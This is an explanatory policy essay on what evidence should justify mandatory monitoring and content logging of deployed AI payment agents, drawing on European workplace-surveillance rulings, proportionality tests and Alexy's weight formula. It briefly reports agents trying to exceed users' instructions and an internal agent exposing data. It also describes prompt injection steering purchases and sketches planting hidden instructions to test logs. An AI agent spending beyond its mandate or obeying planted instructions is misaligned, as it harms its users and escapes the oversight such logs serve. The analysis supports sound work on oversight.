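# Evidence thresholds for mandatory monitoring of deployed AI agents

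## The question and its terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as browsers, code or payment services. As companies deploy agents, lawmakers have begun to ask whether to make monitoring them compulsory. An evidence threshold is the kind and amount of evidence that lawmakers should need before doing so. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill on payment agents, which buy things and move money for their users. The bill would require every company that runs one to keep content logs for six months. These logs record what the agent did and when, along with the prompts, documents, outputs and written reasoning it handled. The question is what the bill's sponsors should have to show before it becomes law.

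The bill is invented, but its parts are familiar. *Right to History* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months for high-risk systems, a legal class that includes some uses in fields such as lending and employment. The Act refers to recording "events", and the bill would add content. Banks have a reason to want content recorded. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. When a customer disputes a purchase, the date and amount will not settle whether the agent exceeded that authorisation.

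In October 2026, several large US banks were blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts after reports that some agents had tried to go beyond their users' instructions. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* adds that no confirmed report shows a customer losing money. Whether this evidence is enough to justify a law requiring monitoring depends on several things that are easy to confuse.

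### Agents and deployment

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 systems, defines an agent by four properties: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct interaction with the world through tools, and generality, or the ability to handle loose instructions. All four are matters of degree, which suits a survey but would cause problems in a statute, because a company has to know whether the law applies to it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proposes a tighter definition, in which an agent is a system that acts with minimal human intervention once someone has set its objectives, and that operates "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, the quoted words would exempt an agent that had broken its instructions, even though such agents are the reason for a monitoring law.

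*When AI Agents Pay*, by the Swiss lawyer Peter Ruggle, distinguishes three kinds of payment according to who decides and what the software does. In an AI-assisted payment, the software recommends and a person approves. In an AI-executed payment, the person decides and the software carries out the order, as when a voice assistant transfers 50 francs on command. In an agentic payment, the software decides and pays within limits the user set beforehand. Ruggle's example is an instruction to book a suitable hotel in Geneva next week for no more than 700 francs. The customer gives this instruction without knowing which hotel the software will choose or what the exact price will be.

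Companies use the word more loosely. In September 2026, the payments firm GoCardless went live with what it describes as the UK's first agentic account-to-account payment, a donation to the food-bank charity Trussell. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) explains that an agent talks the donor through the options in a chat window, and the donor then confirms the payment in a checkout. Under Ruggle's division, that looks like an AI-assisted payment. The case for keeping its content logs is also weaker, since the donor's confirmation already shows what they agreed to.

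An agent is deployed once it is in use for real work. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treat a system as deployed once it enters "at least partial working operation", so a pilot with real customers counts. An agent that a company uses only internally also counts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

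Agents in training or under evaluation are not deployed, even if they cause damage. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a testing incident at OpenAI, but it helped prompt a bill on how organisations deploy agents, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Deployed agents may behave as the tested agents did, but the incident alone is not enough to establish this.

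### Monitoring, logging and testing

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement of a system after deployment, including evaluation and data collection. That definition is too broad for a legal duty because it covers activities that impose very different burdens. Monitoring in the narrower sense means that a person or another program follows what the agent does while it works, to spot trouble and perhaps step in. Logging means keeping a record, which nobody may ever read. Testing means giving the agent tasks the tester chooses and observing the result, which can often be done without looking at any customer's affairs.

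The AI Act treats logging and oversight as separate requirements. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems allow the automatic recording of events, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee them during use. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log does not discharge the duty of oversight. A payment company could comply with the imagined bill by logging everything, even if no one read the logs. The logs could help settle a dispute afterward, but the company would have no warning of it.

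Logs also differ in what they record. An event log records what an agent did and when, but not the content it handled. That may be enough for simple purposes. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that an agent's audit trail must reconstruct the whole chain of decisions and actions, and an event log records mainly the actions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising a UK report on agentic finance, separates goal data (what the agent is trying to achieve, for whom and why) from observation data and outcome data. An event log of the Geneva booking would contain most of the outcome data and little or no goal data.

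The fuller record is expensive to keep. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities and pulling credit histories. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with another agent, storing and processing the data would become impractically expensive, and that the data is in any case held by several companies that do not share it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds a privacy problem, which is that the log contains the data it is meant to protect.

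### A company's choice and a legal duty

The banks did not have to prove anything to a regulator before they blocked outside agents. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Morgan Stanley blocked them even though a spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. This is hard to fault as a business decision, because the bank bears much of the loss if the decision is wrong and can reverse it quickly.

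A company may reasonably monitor its agents on suspicion alone, but a legislature that requires every company to do so owes those companies and their customers a reason. The mandate would cover companies whose agents have caused no trouble, the logs would contain customers' purchases and messages, and repeal would take time. The evidence threshold sets how strong the legislature's reason must be.

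Monitoring can fall between free choice and legal duty. GoCardless applied to join a live-testing programme run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, and tested its agent there. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) says that companies can use contracts to require suppliers to carry out periodic reviews and audits of deployed agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in September 2026, would have NIST write standards that cover, among other things, tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. Axios describes the standards as voluntary for most organisations, with a push for federal contractors to meet them. For a firm that depends on government work, they would be voluntary in name only. It seems right to ask for more evidence as a standard comes closer to being a condition of doing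 business.

Much of the law is still unwritten. The FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* contrasts a US federal preference for voluntary safeguards with binding duties on AI developers in several states, and notes that the mandatory proposals before Congress have not yet become law.

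### The five parts of a threshold

An evidence threshold has five parts: which problem the sponsors must show, in which group, how serious it must be, how strong the proof must be, and who must supply it. A dispute over whether there is "enough evidence" can be about any of these parts, and people who disagree about one may think they disagree about another.

A payment agent may spend outside its mandate, obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page (a prompt injection), or give away a password. Content logs help with overspending because they preserve the mandate, so someone can check the purchase against it. If a password is stolen, the logs would help investigators afterwards but prevent little, so even plentiful evidence of password theft would be weak support for this bill. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that European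 Commission officials called on developers to have monitoring tools in place after hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those incidents are also weak support, because they concern security at AI developers and have little bearing on whether a shopping agent buys the wrong thing.

The danger of an activity is also different from a demonstrated problem, which is a documented pattern of that danger in the group the law would monitor. Moving money, for example, is hazardous whoever does it. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* makes this distinction about the October reports, which "describe a risk, not proof of widespread unauthorised transfers".

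Which agents a rule covers matters as much as the problem it addresses. Many of the cases behind those reports involved outside assistants that logged in with customers' own passwords. The imagined bill would reach every company that runs a payment agent, including those that work only through bank-approved connections. These agents may all share a weakness, since many may run on the same few underlying models, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support. Drafters can also choose a narrower group. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI Agent Act deals with agents that a user has expressly authorised to act on a large online platform. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that this means a platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month.

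Seriousness depends on how often something goes wrong, how bad it is, and whether anyone can undo it. The chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab said his firm blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, IBTimes UK reports. Without a denominator, that count gives no rate, and it doesn't show what the agents would have done once inside. A badly chosen hotel room at 700 francs is an annoyance, while an emptied savings account may be a catastrophe for its owner, so a threshold could reasonably require monitoring after fewer emptied accounts than bad bookings.

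"Evidence-based" can also describe very different standards of proof. A legislature might accept a plausible worry, ask for documented incidents, or insist on audited rates that it can compare with the mistakes people make when they pay for things themselves. Much of the October evidence came from unnamed sources. According to Gulf News, a banking source also cautioned that nobody can automatically call an agent's activity unauthorised if the account holder willingly handed over the login. Counts of blocked logins therefore measure the bank's policy at least as much as the agents' conduct.

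The hardest part is deciding who must supply the proof. Companies hold most of the records, though the burden would naturally fall on whoever wants to impose the duty. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that developers do not know how customers use their models unless the deployer, the company that puts the system to use, monitors that use and reports back. A participant in one of NIST's workshops complained that what gets recorded as an incident depends heavily on news coverage. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, cites the lack of visibility as part of his case for the bill. In his office's release, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), he argues that agents are loose in networks and "nobody can see them or verify who built them".

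He has a point, because if only logs can reveal a problem, a rule that requires evidence of the problem before logging can never be satisfied. But some ignorance always remains, so accepting it as sufficient reason would justify logging almost anything. Ignorance is a better reason to investigate, through a light or temporary measure or by making companies hand over the incident records they already have, than to log six months of everyone's prompts. In a letter to the Treasury on agents in finance, quoted by Biometric Update, Warner follows roughly this order, asking the department to understand the uses and risks of agents and to develop rules.

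### General and targeted measures

The kind of evidence needed also depends on whom the measure covers. A general measure, such as the imagined bill or a random check, applies to a whole group without suspicion of any member. A targeted measure applies to a particular person, agent or system because of specific facts about it. For example, a regulator might order one company to keep content logs for one agent after a run of transfers that the company's customers did not recognise. Before imposing a targeted measure, a regulator would usually want reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that would lead a sensible observer to suspect that person or system. A general measure has to rest on evidence about the group, because such facts do not exist for every member.

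A general measure need not treat everyone alike. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to monitor an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications more heavily than one that summarises meeting notes. This is still a general measure because the level of monitoring depends on the kind of work, not on suspicion of anyone. General and targeted monitoring can also work in sequence. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged. Such an arrangement needs one justification for checking everyone lightly and another for the rule that decides whom to examine closely.

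### Why workplace law is a useful source

Legislatures are only starting to argue about agents in these terms, but courts and arbitrators have handled similar disputes in workplace law for decades. Employers have wanted to test or watch people in safety-critical work, where an error can directly cause grave harm, and workers have objected to the intrusion. The courts and arbitrators had to decide between them and give their reasons in public. In disputes over random testing, for example, Canadian arbitrators have generally required an employer to show a problem in its own workplace, and have not accepted the danger of the job as reason enough. A legislature can ask whether the same requirement makes sense for payment agents. Many courts use a proportionality test, under which a measure must have a legitimate aim, serve that aim, be the mildest effective means of doing so, and do no more harm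 than good.

The comparison between agents and workers has limits, because a worker has a body and a private life that the law protects, and nobody has established that an agent has an equivalent. When a company logs its agent's work, it intrudes mainly on the people whose messages, purchases and jobs the agent handles.

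## Suspicion rules for watching particular workers

An employer who suspects a worker of stealing may want to film him, have him followed or read his messages, often without telling him. European courts sometimes allow this, depending largely on what the employer knew beforehand. Their rulings give some idea of how much a regulator should know before ordering a company to keep content logs for a particular AI agent.

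### The factors in Bărbulescu

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man whose employer had asked him to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' enquiries. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, monitored his messages on the account and dismissed him for breaking the ban during working hours. The court hears complaints against states, so it had to decide whether the Romanian courts had protected him properly. It found, by eleven votes to six, a violation of his right to respect for private life and correspondence, according to its press release, *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017).

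The judgment set out what national courts should consider when an employer monitors communications. The European Court of Human Rights' *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) adapts the list to workplace cameras and gives six factors:

- Notice: whether the employer told the worker, clearly and in advance, that monitoring would take place and what kind it would be.
- Extent: how far the monitoring intrudes, given how private the place is, how long it lasts, how much it covers and how many people see the results.
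- Reasons: whether the employer has legitimate grounds. More intrusive monitoring needs weightier ones.
- Milder means: whether the employer could have achieved its aim with less intrusion.
- Consequences: what happens to the worker, and whether the employer uses the results only for the stated aim.
- Safeguards: for example, informing staff representatives, declaring the measure to an independent body or giving workers a way to complain.

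Courts weigh these factors together, as in other proportionality tests, so failing one does not automatically make the monitoring unlawful. If the employer gave no notice, the other protections matter more. This approach is flexible, but an employer cannot tell from the list how much suspicion it needs before hiding a camera.

### Hidden cameras at the tills

*López Ribalda* comes closer to an answer. In March 2009, the manager of a supermarket in Barcelona province noticed that stock levels and sales did not match. He found losses of €7,780 for February and €17,971 for March, and by the end of May the total was almost €58,000. On 15 June he installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden ones facing the checkout counters. The company told staff about the visible cameras and that it suspected theft, but did not tell them or the staff committee about the hidden ones. According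 to the dismissal letters, the hidden cameras filmed cashiers scanning goods and then cancelling the purchases, so that customers and colleagues left without paying. The company dismissed 14 employees, and five of them took their case to the European Court of Human Rights.

A chamber of the court found in 2018 that Spain had violated the workers' right to private life. The Grand Chamber reheard the case and disagreed. It noted that the cameras covered only the checkout area, where the thefts were likely to have happened, and that filming stopped after ten days, once the company had identified those responsible. Only three people watched the recordings before the workers learned of them, and one was the union representative. The checkout was also open to the public, and workers can expect less privacy there than in an office or a changing room. But the cashiers could not avoid the cameras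 at any point in their working day, and they lost their jobs because of the recordings.

The lack of notice was harder to excuse because Spanish law required employers to give it. The court held that only an overriding need to protect significant public or private interests could justify omitting notice. It refused to accept that "the slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing might justify covert filming. But the employer reasonably suspected serious misconduct and the losses were large, and the court thought that these together could amount to a weighty justification. The suspicion that several employees were acting together strengthened the employer's case.

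The court considered both the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the problem, and the supermarket's stock figures strengthened its case on both points. A manager missing €50 from one till might have equally good evidence of theft, but the court probably would not have let him hide cameras.

The judgment does not give employers a general licence to use hidden cameras. The court was reviewing whether the Spanish courts had stayed within the discretion that the Convention leaves to states, and it would have liked them to look harder at milder alternatives. It also relied on remedies that the workers had not used, including a complaint to the data protection agency, which could have fined the company. The filming turned out to be short, but the employer had never set an end date. An order to log a particular agent's content could avoid this weakness by stating when it expires.

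### The German rule

Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets employers process a worker's personal data to detect crimes only if they have "a documented reason to believe" that the worker has committed one while employed (English text from DSGVO-Portal's *Data processing for employment-related purposes*). The processing must also be necessary to investigate the crime, and the worker's legitimate interests must not outweigh it. This was section 32 until May 2018, according to Mondaq's *Digital Surveillance In The Workplace*, so the main cases cite the old number.

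A "documented reason" could mean anything from a hunch noted in a file to near-certainty. *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2016), a ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) on a dismissal without notice, sets a fairly low standard. The employer, a car dealership, found spare parts missing in stocktakes in November 2013 and February 2014. It posted a notice about the losses and barred everyone except the two storekeepers from the parts store. Talking to the storekeepers did not explain the losses. In March it installed a camera in the store that only the storekeepers and the site manager knew about. In July the camera filmed a mechanic, employed there since 1979, taking a packet of brake pads from a shelf and pocketing it.

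The regional labour court had refused to consider the footage, finding that the dealership had no concrete suspicion when filming began. The Federal Labour Court sent the case back for more fact-finding. It held that an employer needs only a simple initial suspicion, based on concrete facts and going beyond vague indications or conjecture. The employer does not have to show that a crime is highly probable. The suspicion can concern a group rather than one particular person, as long as the group is clearly limited by location and function. Repeated losses of parts that are easy to carry away could be enough, even if the quantities were not large.

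The dealership's earlier steps greatly helped its case. Before the ban, mechanics had been allowed to fetch parts for repairs, so a mechanic's presence at the shelves was not evidence of wrongdoing. After the ban, the camera could film only people who had ignored it and the storekeepers, who had agreed to the filming, according to the employer. The court thought bag searches would have been no milder, because they would also have affected workers who had obeyed the ban. The court was less strict about how long the filming lasted. The camera ran for almost four months before it filmed the mechanic, but the court considered the intrusion slight for someone who was not supposed to be in the store.

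In *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that a suspected serious breach of contract can justify covert observation even if it is not a crime, but only under conditions comparable to those for uncovering a crime. A toolmaker suspected that an employee on long-term sick leave was working for his sons' competing company, which had sent one of the toolmaker's customers an email praising the man's 38 years of experience. The toolmaker hired a detective, who posed as a driver for a client and reported seeing the employee at work there.

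Four weeks later, the same court ruled against an employer that had used a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke. Schreiner (2018), in *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*, describes an IT firm that banned private internet use. The firm emailed its staff that it would log all internet traffic and asked anyone who disagreed to object, but nobody did. It then installed a keylogger that also took regular screenshots on a web developer's computer. The data showed that he had been programming a computer game and handling emails for his father's business, and had spent much more time on private matters than he admitted. The firm dismissed him, but he won his case in every court.

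The firm had not suspected him of anything serious before it installed the program. *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017), a German summary of the ruling, explains that covert keylogging requires concrete facts about the employee that support a suspicion of a crime or another serious breach. The email to staff did not make up for the lack of suspicion. It had not mentioned that the firm would save every keystroke, and the court did not accept silence as consent. According to Schreiner, the court considered the intrusion comparable to constant video surveillance.

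### Why suspicion has to come first

The footage of the mechanic and the keylogger data both pointed to misconduct, but only the dealership had grounds for suspicion before it started monitoring. It had two bad stocktakes and, it seems, further losses after the ban. The IT firm had no such evidence until it collected the keylogger data. If findings could justify surveillance afterwards, an employer could watch everyone and defend only the cases in which it found something. The people it had watched for no reason might never find out, let alone go to court.

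Writing the suspicion down beforehand also guards against hindsight. An employer that has already seen the footage can easily persuade itself that it was suspicious all along. A dated note records what the employer knew, whom it suspected and of what, so a judge can compare the note with what the employer did. Missing brake pads, for example, may justify a camera in the parts store but not one in the canteen. The note also helps the employer decide when to stop monitoring, either because it has confirmed the suspicion or because it no longer has reason to hold it.

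German courts are less strict about the paperwork than the statute might suggest. In the dealership case, the Bundesarbeitsgericht said that employers must in principle make the record before they collect the data. But it would not exclude evidence because of gaps in the record if the employer could prove in court that concrete facts supported the suspicion. This is reasonable when the facts are dated stocktakes, but it would be riskier if the only support were a manager's recollection.

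A court may use findings from surveillance even when they cannot justify the surveillance itself. The German court excluded the keylogger data, and the IT firm lost because it could not prove its case without them. In comments published with Schreiner's report, the Austrian lawyer Birgit Vogt-Majarek expects that Austria's Supreme Court would treat the same surveillance as unlawful but probably admit the evidence. The worker could still seek an injunction and damages. The Austrian approach seems better suited to AI agents. If a regulator demanded an agent's content logs without proper grounds, and the logs revealed that the agent was emptying customers' accounts, the regulator could still stop the agent under this approach, and the company could have a remedy for the unlawful order.

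### Section 26 after 2023

Section 26 is less legally secure than it was when the court decided these cases. In March 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar provision from the German state of Hesse, in a dispute over teachers' video lessons. It held that national provisions on employee data must add more specific rules to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. If they merely repeat its conditions, national courts must disregard them unless they have another legal basis in the Regulation. The Hessian provision closely resembled the opening sentence of section 26, which lets employers process data that is necessary for the employment relationship. The sentence on detecting crimes imposes a condition of its own, so the case for still applying it is stronger, but the ruling did not settle the point.

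The January 2025 amendment to the Act appears not to have changed section 26. DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, lists only sections 10 and 12 to 15 as amended. The suspicion requirement might well outlast section 26 anyway, because the Federal Labour Court was already applying it to hidden cameras in 2003 to protect workers' constitutional right of personality. The court points out that when the legislature wrote the requirement into the Act in 2009, it meant only to summarise existing case law.

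### Dangers that nobody has noticed

A suspicion rule needs some evidence to raise suspicion in the first place. The supermarket and the dealership both had stock records, which they kept for everyone and without suspecting anyone. Without records like these, a suspicion rule can protect a wrongdoer indefinitely, especially one who is good at hiding what he is doing. This is a serious objection in safety-critical work, where an inspector who falsifies reports may give no sign of it until something fails. People may also have little idea what the warning signs would be for a new kind of AI agent.

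The usual reply is that suspicion rules restrict only close or secret monitoring, and that employers can still make milder checks if they announce them. Schreiner reports that the keylogger ruling would have let the firm monitor browser histories without prior suspicion, as long as it did not examine the content of what its staff did online. He advises employers to rely on random checks or on a specific, documented suspicion. A browser history is similar to an event log, and the content behind it is similar to a content log. A legislature could openly require event logs for all payment agents, and allow a regulator to demand content logs only for an agent whose event log looked suspicious. A run of payments to a recipient that none of the agent's users had dealt with before might count as suspicious.

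This works only for problems that show up in the lighter record. The Bundesarbeitsgericht accepted the hidden camera partly because open surveillance does little to expose conduct that people try to conceal. An event log can miss a different kind of problem. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, a payment agent might buy an ordinary item at an ordinary price from the attacker's shop, and the log would show nothing unusual. Customer complaints might eventually reveal the pattern, but only after some customers had lost money. To catch such cases earlier, a legislature would have to require content logs for every agent, and suspicion of one agent could not justify that.

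## How a proportionality test works

In many legal systems, a law requiring content logs for every payment agent, without grounds for suspicion, would have to pass a proportionality test. The four steps of the test are legitimate aim, suitability (whether the measure serves the aim), necessity (whether a milder measure would work as well) and balance (whether the measure does more harm than good). A measure that fails any step fails the test. The Bărbulescu factors address many of the same questions, but a court weighs them together.

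A person who challenges a measure normally has to show that it interferes with a right, and the government then has to justify the interference. The government must prove something different at each step. Two versions of the imagined bill illustrate this. The original requires content logs, and a milder version requires only event logs.

### Aim and suitability

Both versions aim to protect customers from agents that spend money in ways the customers did not agree to, either because the agent misread its instructions or an attacker steered it. The sponsors need very little evidence at this step, since they only have to name an aim that the law recognises, and protecting people's money is plainly one. They still need to word the aim carefully, because the bill is judged against it at every later step. Almost any log seems to help "make agents safe", but someone can check whether the logs would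 catch purchases outside the customer's mandate.

That check is the suitability step. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under EU law, a measure must reach a minimum level of effectiveness and pursue its aim consistently. A bill that covered banks' agents but exempted retailers' agents doing the same work might fail on consistency. The two kinds of log differ in effectiveness. If the agent in the Geneva example paid 900 francs for a hotel room, only a content log would show that this broke the customer's limit of 700. An event log could still expose a string of payments to a stranger. It would probably pass, since a measure does not have to solve the whole problem.

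Mougan and colleagues are concerned with tests of AI models, not with logs of agents in use. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks of those models. The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on how much testing it can fairly demand, and the paper reports what came out of them. Its two lead authors work at the AI Office, although they write in a personal capacity. They suggest four criteria for deciding whether a test is informative enough to be suitable:

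- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human error.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that none does.
- Specific: it concerns the risk in question.
- Rigorous: it meets the standards of measurement science, including validity and reliability.

A regulator could ask the same of evidence about logs. Researchers could take several hundred purchases by agents, redirect some of them with hidden instructions, and give one group of investigators the event logs and another the content logs. They would then count how many of the redirected purchases each group found. This trial would be much more useful to the sponsors than a list of incidents, because it would show whether content logs help investigators find more of the redirected purchases. If the two groups did equally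 well, the content-log bill would probably fail the next step.

### Necessity

A measure is unnecessary if a milder one would be equally effective. Event logs are milder than content logs, but they can miss a purchase that an attacker's hidden instruction caused, whereas a content log would contain the instruction. Because event logs are less effective against this danger, their availability doesn't make the content-log bill unnecessary.

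The bill could also require a company to keep the event log and a signed copy of the customer's mandate, which would settle the dispute over the hotel without preserving the rest of the conversation. Or it could require content logs only for a random sample of purchases, or for thirty days instead of six months. The sponsors cannot prove that no milder measure exists, so in practice opponents suggest alternatives and the government has to explain why they would not work as well. The German labour court considered alternatives to bag searches in this way in the case of the stolen brake pads.

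The comparison requires evidence about a test's burdens as well as its results. Mougan and colleagues count two kinds of burden. One is intrusiveness, or how far a test interferes with the provider's business, the model's infrastructure or users' experience. The other is resources, which include the work of developing a test and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it. Their list does not mention users' privacy. The omission may matter little for tests run on a model in a laboratory, but it would be serious for content logs, which expose customers' messages and purchases.

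Mougan and colleagues illustrate necessity with three existing tests of whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in open-source code. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it gives the model key information, including which sections of code contain the planted flaws. BountyBench more closely matches security experts' working conditions, but it requires several connected systems. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. They conclude that all three tests pass the necessity step, because each can reach some level of effectiveness that neither of the others can reach as cheaply.

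The necessity test is therefore less strict than its name suggests, because it rules out an option only if another is at least as effective and less burdensome. Event logs and content logs would probably both pass, since event logs are less burdensome and content logs reveal more.

Deciding what counts as "equally effective" is also difficult. One test may reveal more about one aspect of a risk and less about another, and the results depend on choices such as how the testers draw their samples. Mougan and colleagues want researchers to develop a set of measures for comparing tests, but accept that someone will still have to judge whether the remaining differences matter. Comparing logs would require the same judgment if, for example, content logs revealed more hidden instructions but overwhelmed the staff who had to read them.

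### Balance

The last step is to weigh the measure's benefit against its burden. In *Irving* (2013), for example, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an arbitration board's decision that random alcohol tests at a paper mill intruded too much on workers' privacy for the small safety gain the employer could expect. In EU law, a measure fails only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. Regulators also have some discretion when the assessment is complex and technical and a court would be no better placed to make it. A company challenging a logging order would therefore struggle to win a close case, even though the regulator must give reasons for the order.

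According to Mougan and colleagues, the regulator should estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, consider how confident it is in those estimates, and update them as new information arrives. If it has no estimates yet, it can start from early indicators, such as how widely a provider has released a model. It should also consider the provider's size and whether the provider caused some of its own difficulty in complying. For example, a payment company that had built its agent without any way to export logs would have a weak objection to the cost of adding one.

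They also suggest testing in stages. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval, because a model that fails even when pointed to the flaw is unlikely to succeed in the real world. A success would be only a weak sign of danger, so the regulator would then require BountyBench or CyberGym. It would continue testing until it was confident enough in its risk estimate. This fits the precautionary principle, which is also binding in EU law and allows action under uncertainty.

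The same reasoning works less well for a scheme that starts with event logs and adds content logs only for suspicious agents. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model will fail a harder one, but a clean event log is much weaker evidence that an agent is safe. Regulators would need another way to look for problems that event logs miss, such as planting hidden instructions on test websites and sending agents to shop there.

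Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how informative a test must be before a regulator may require it, when two tests are equally effective, or how to make tests cheaper and less intrusive without losing information. They also describe weighing information against burden as an open challenge, and they ask researchers who develop tests to publish each test's burden alongside its effectiveness. Until methods for settling these questions exist, regulators will have to rely more on their own judgement and may demand too little or too much.

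### Alexy's weight formula

In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tries to make that judgement more orderly by setting out two laws of balancing. The first is that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. The second is that a graver interference with a right needs more certain premises, which amounts to an evidence threshold that rises with the intrusiveness of the measure.

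He combines the two laws in what he calls the weight formula:

Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

In the logging example, *i* stands for customers' privacy, with which the bill interferes, and *j* stands for the safety of their money, which it protects. The symbols then mean the following:

- Iᵢ is how gravely the bill interferes with privacy.
- Iⱼ is how gravely the safety of customers' money would suffer without the bill.
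- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the abstract weights of the two principles, or how much each matters apart from the case at hand. The right to life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one likes.
- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are.
- Wᵢ,ⱼ is the result, the weight of privacy relative to the safety of money in this case. Above 1, privacy prevails and the bill fails. Below 1, the bill passes. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, which Alexy leaves to discretion.

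Gravity is 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Reliability is 1 if the assumptions are certain or reliable, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. If privacy and the safety of money have equal abstract weights, Wᵢ and Wⱼ cancel out.

Suppose content logs are a serious interference with privacy (4), and a certain one (1), because the law would require them. The danger that agents will empty customers' savings accounts is also serious (4), but the claim that the logs are needed to prevent it is only "not evidently false" (1/4). The result is (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/4) = 4, so the content-log bill fails. Now suppose event logs are a light interference (1), and the sponsors have plausible evidence that the logs are needed to prevent the same danger (1/2). The result is (1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1/2, so the event-log bill passes.

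The two bills differ in both intrusiveness and evidence. To separate the two effects, one can keep the danger serious and work out every combination:

| Interference with privacy | Reliable evidence | Plausible evidence | Not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Moderate (2) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious (4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the danger is serious and a legislature may act in a stalemate, a light interference needs only evidence that is not evidently false, a moderate one needs plausible evidence, and a serious one needs reliable evidence. If the danger were only moderate, content logs would score at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and fail even with reliable evidence. On these assumptions, the risk of badly chosen hotel rooms could never justify content logs.

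The evidence must also support the claim that the measure is needed to avert the harm. Alexy applies the formula to a ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The reliability value there concerns the legislature's assumption that the ban was necessary to avert dangers such as harm to public health, so proof that cannabis was dangerous would not have been enough. Likewise, solid evidence that agents had emptied accounts would leave Rⱼ low for the logging bill if nobody knew whether logs would have helped.

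The cannabis case also shows how the formula can reveal a court's unstated assumption. The court found the legislature's factual premises uncertain but "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. The danger can score at most 4, so the bottom of the fraction can be at most 2. For the ban to be constitutional, the interference with liberty must therefore score 2 or less. This means the court must have regarded a criminal ban as a moderate interference at most. Anyone who considers it a serious interference can identify this as their point of disagreement with the court.

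### Whether the values share a scale

Many legal scholars doubt that anyone can weigh values against each other in this way. Alexy discusses three of them. Jürgen Habermas held that there are no rational standards for weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Bernhard Schlink thought that balancing comes down to subjective decisions. Alexander Aleinikoff objected that the two sides are incommensurable, meaning no common unit can measure both. The logging bill seems to have this problem. Money in a savings account has an exact value, but it isn't clear how many francs would make up for a stranger reading someone's conversation with a shopping assistant.

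Alexy replies that a court compares how important such things are in constitutional terms, rather than comparing the things directly, and that it needs only a rough scale for this. One of his examples is a case about *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later used a slur for his disability. A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with free expression. It considered the first insult a moderate harm at most, because it belonged to a series of jokes in which the magazine gave people silly labels. Damages for that insult were therefore disproportionate. But the court considered the slur a serious harm and found no flaw in awarding damages for it.

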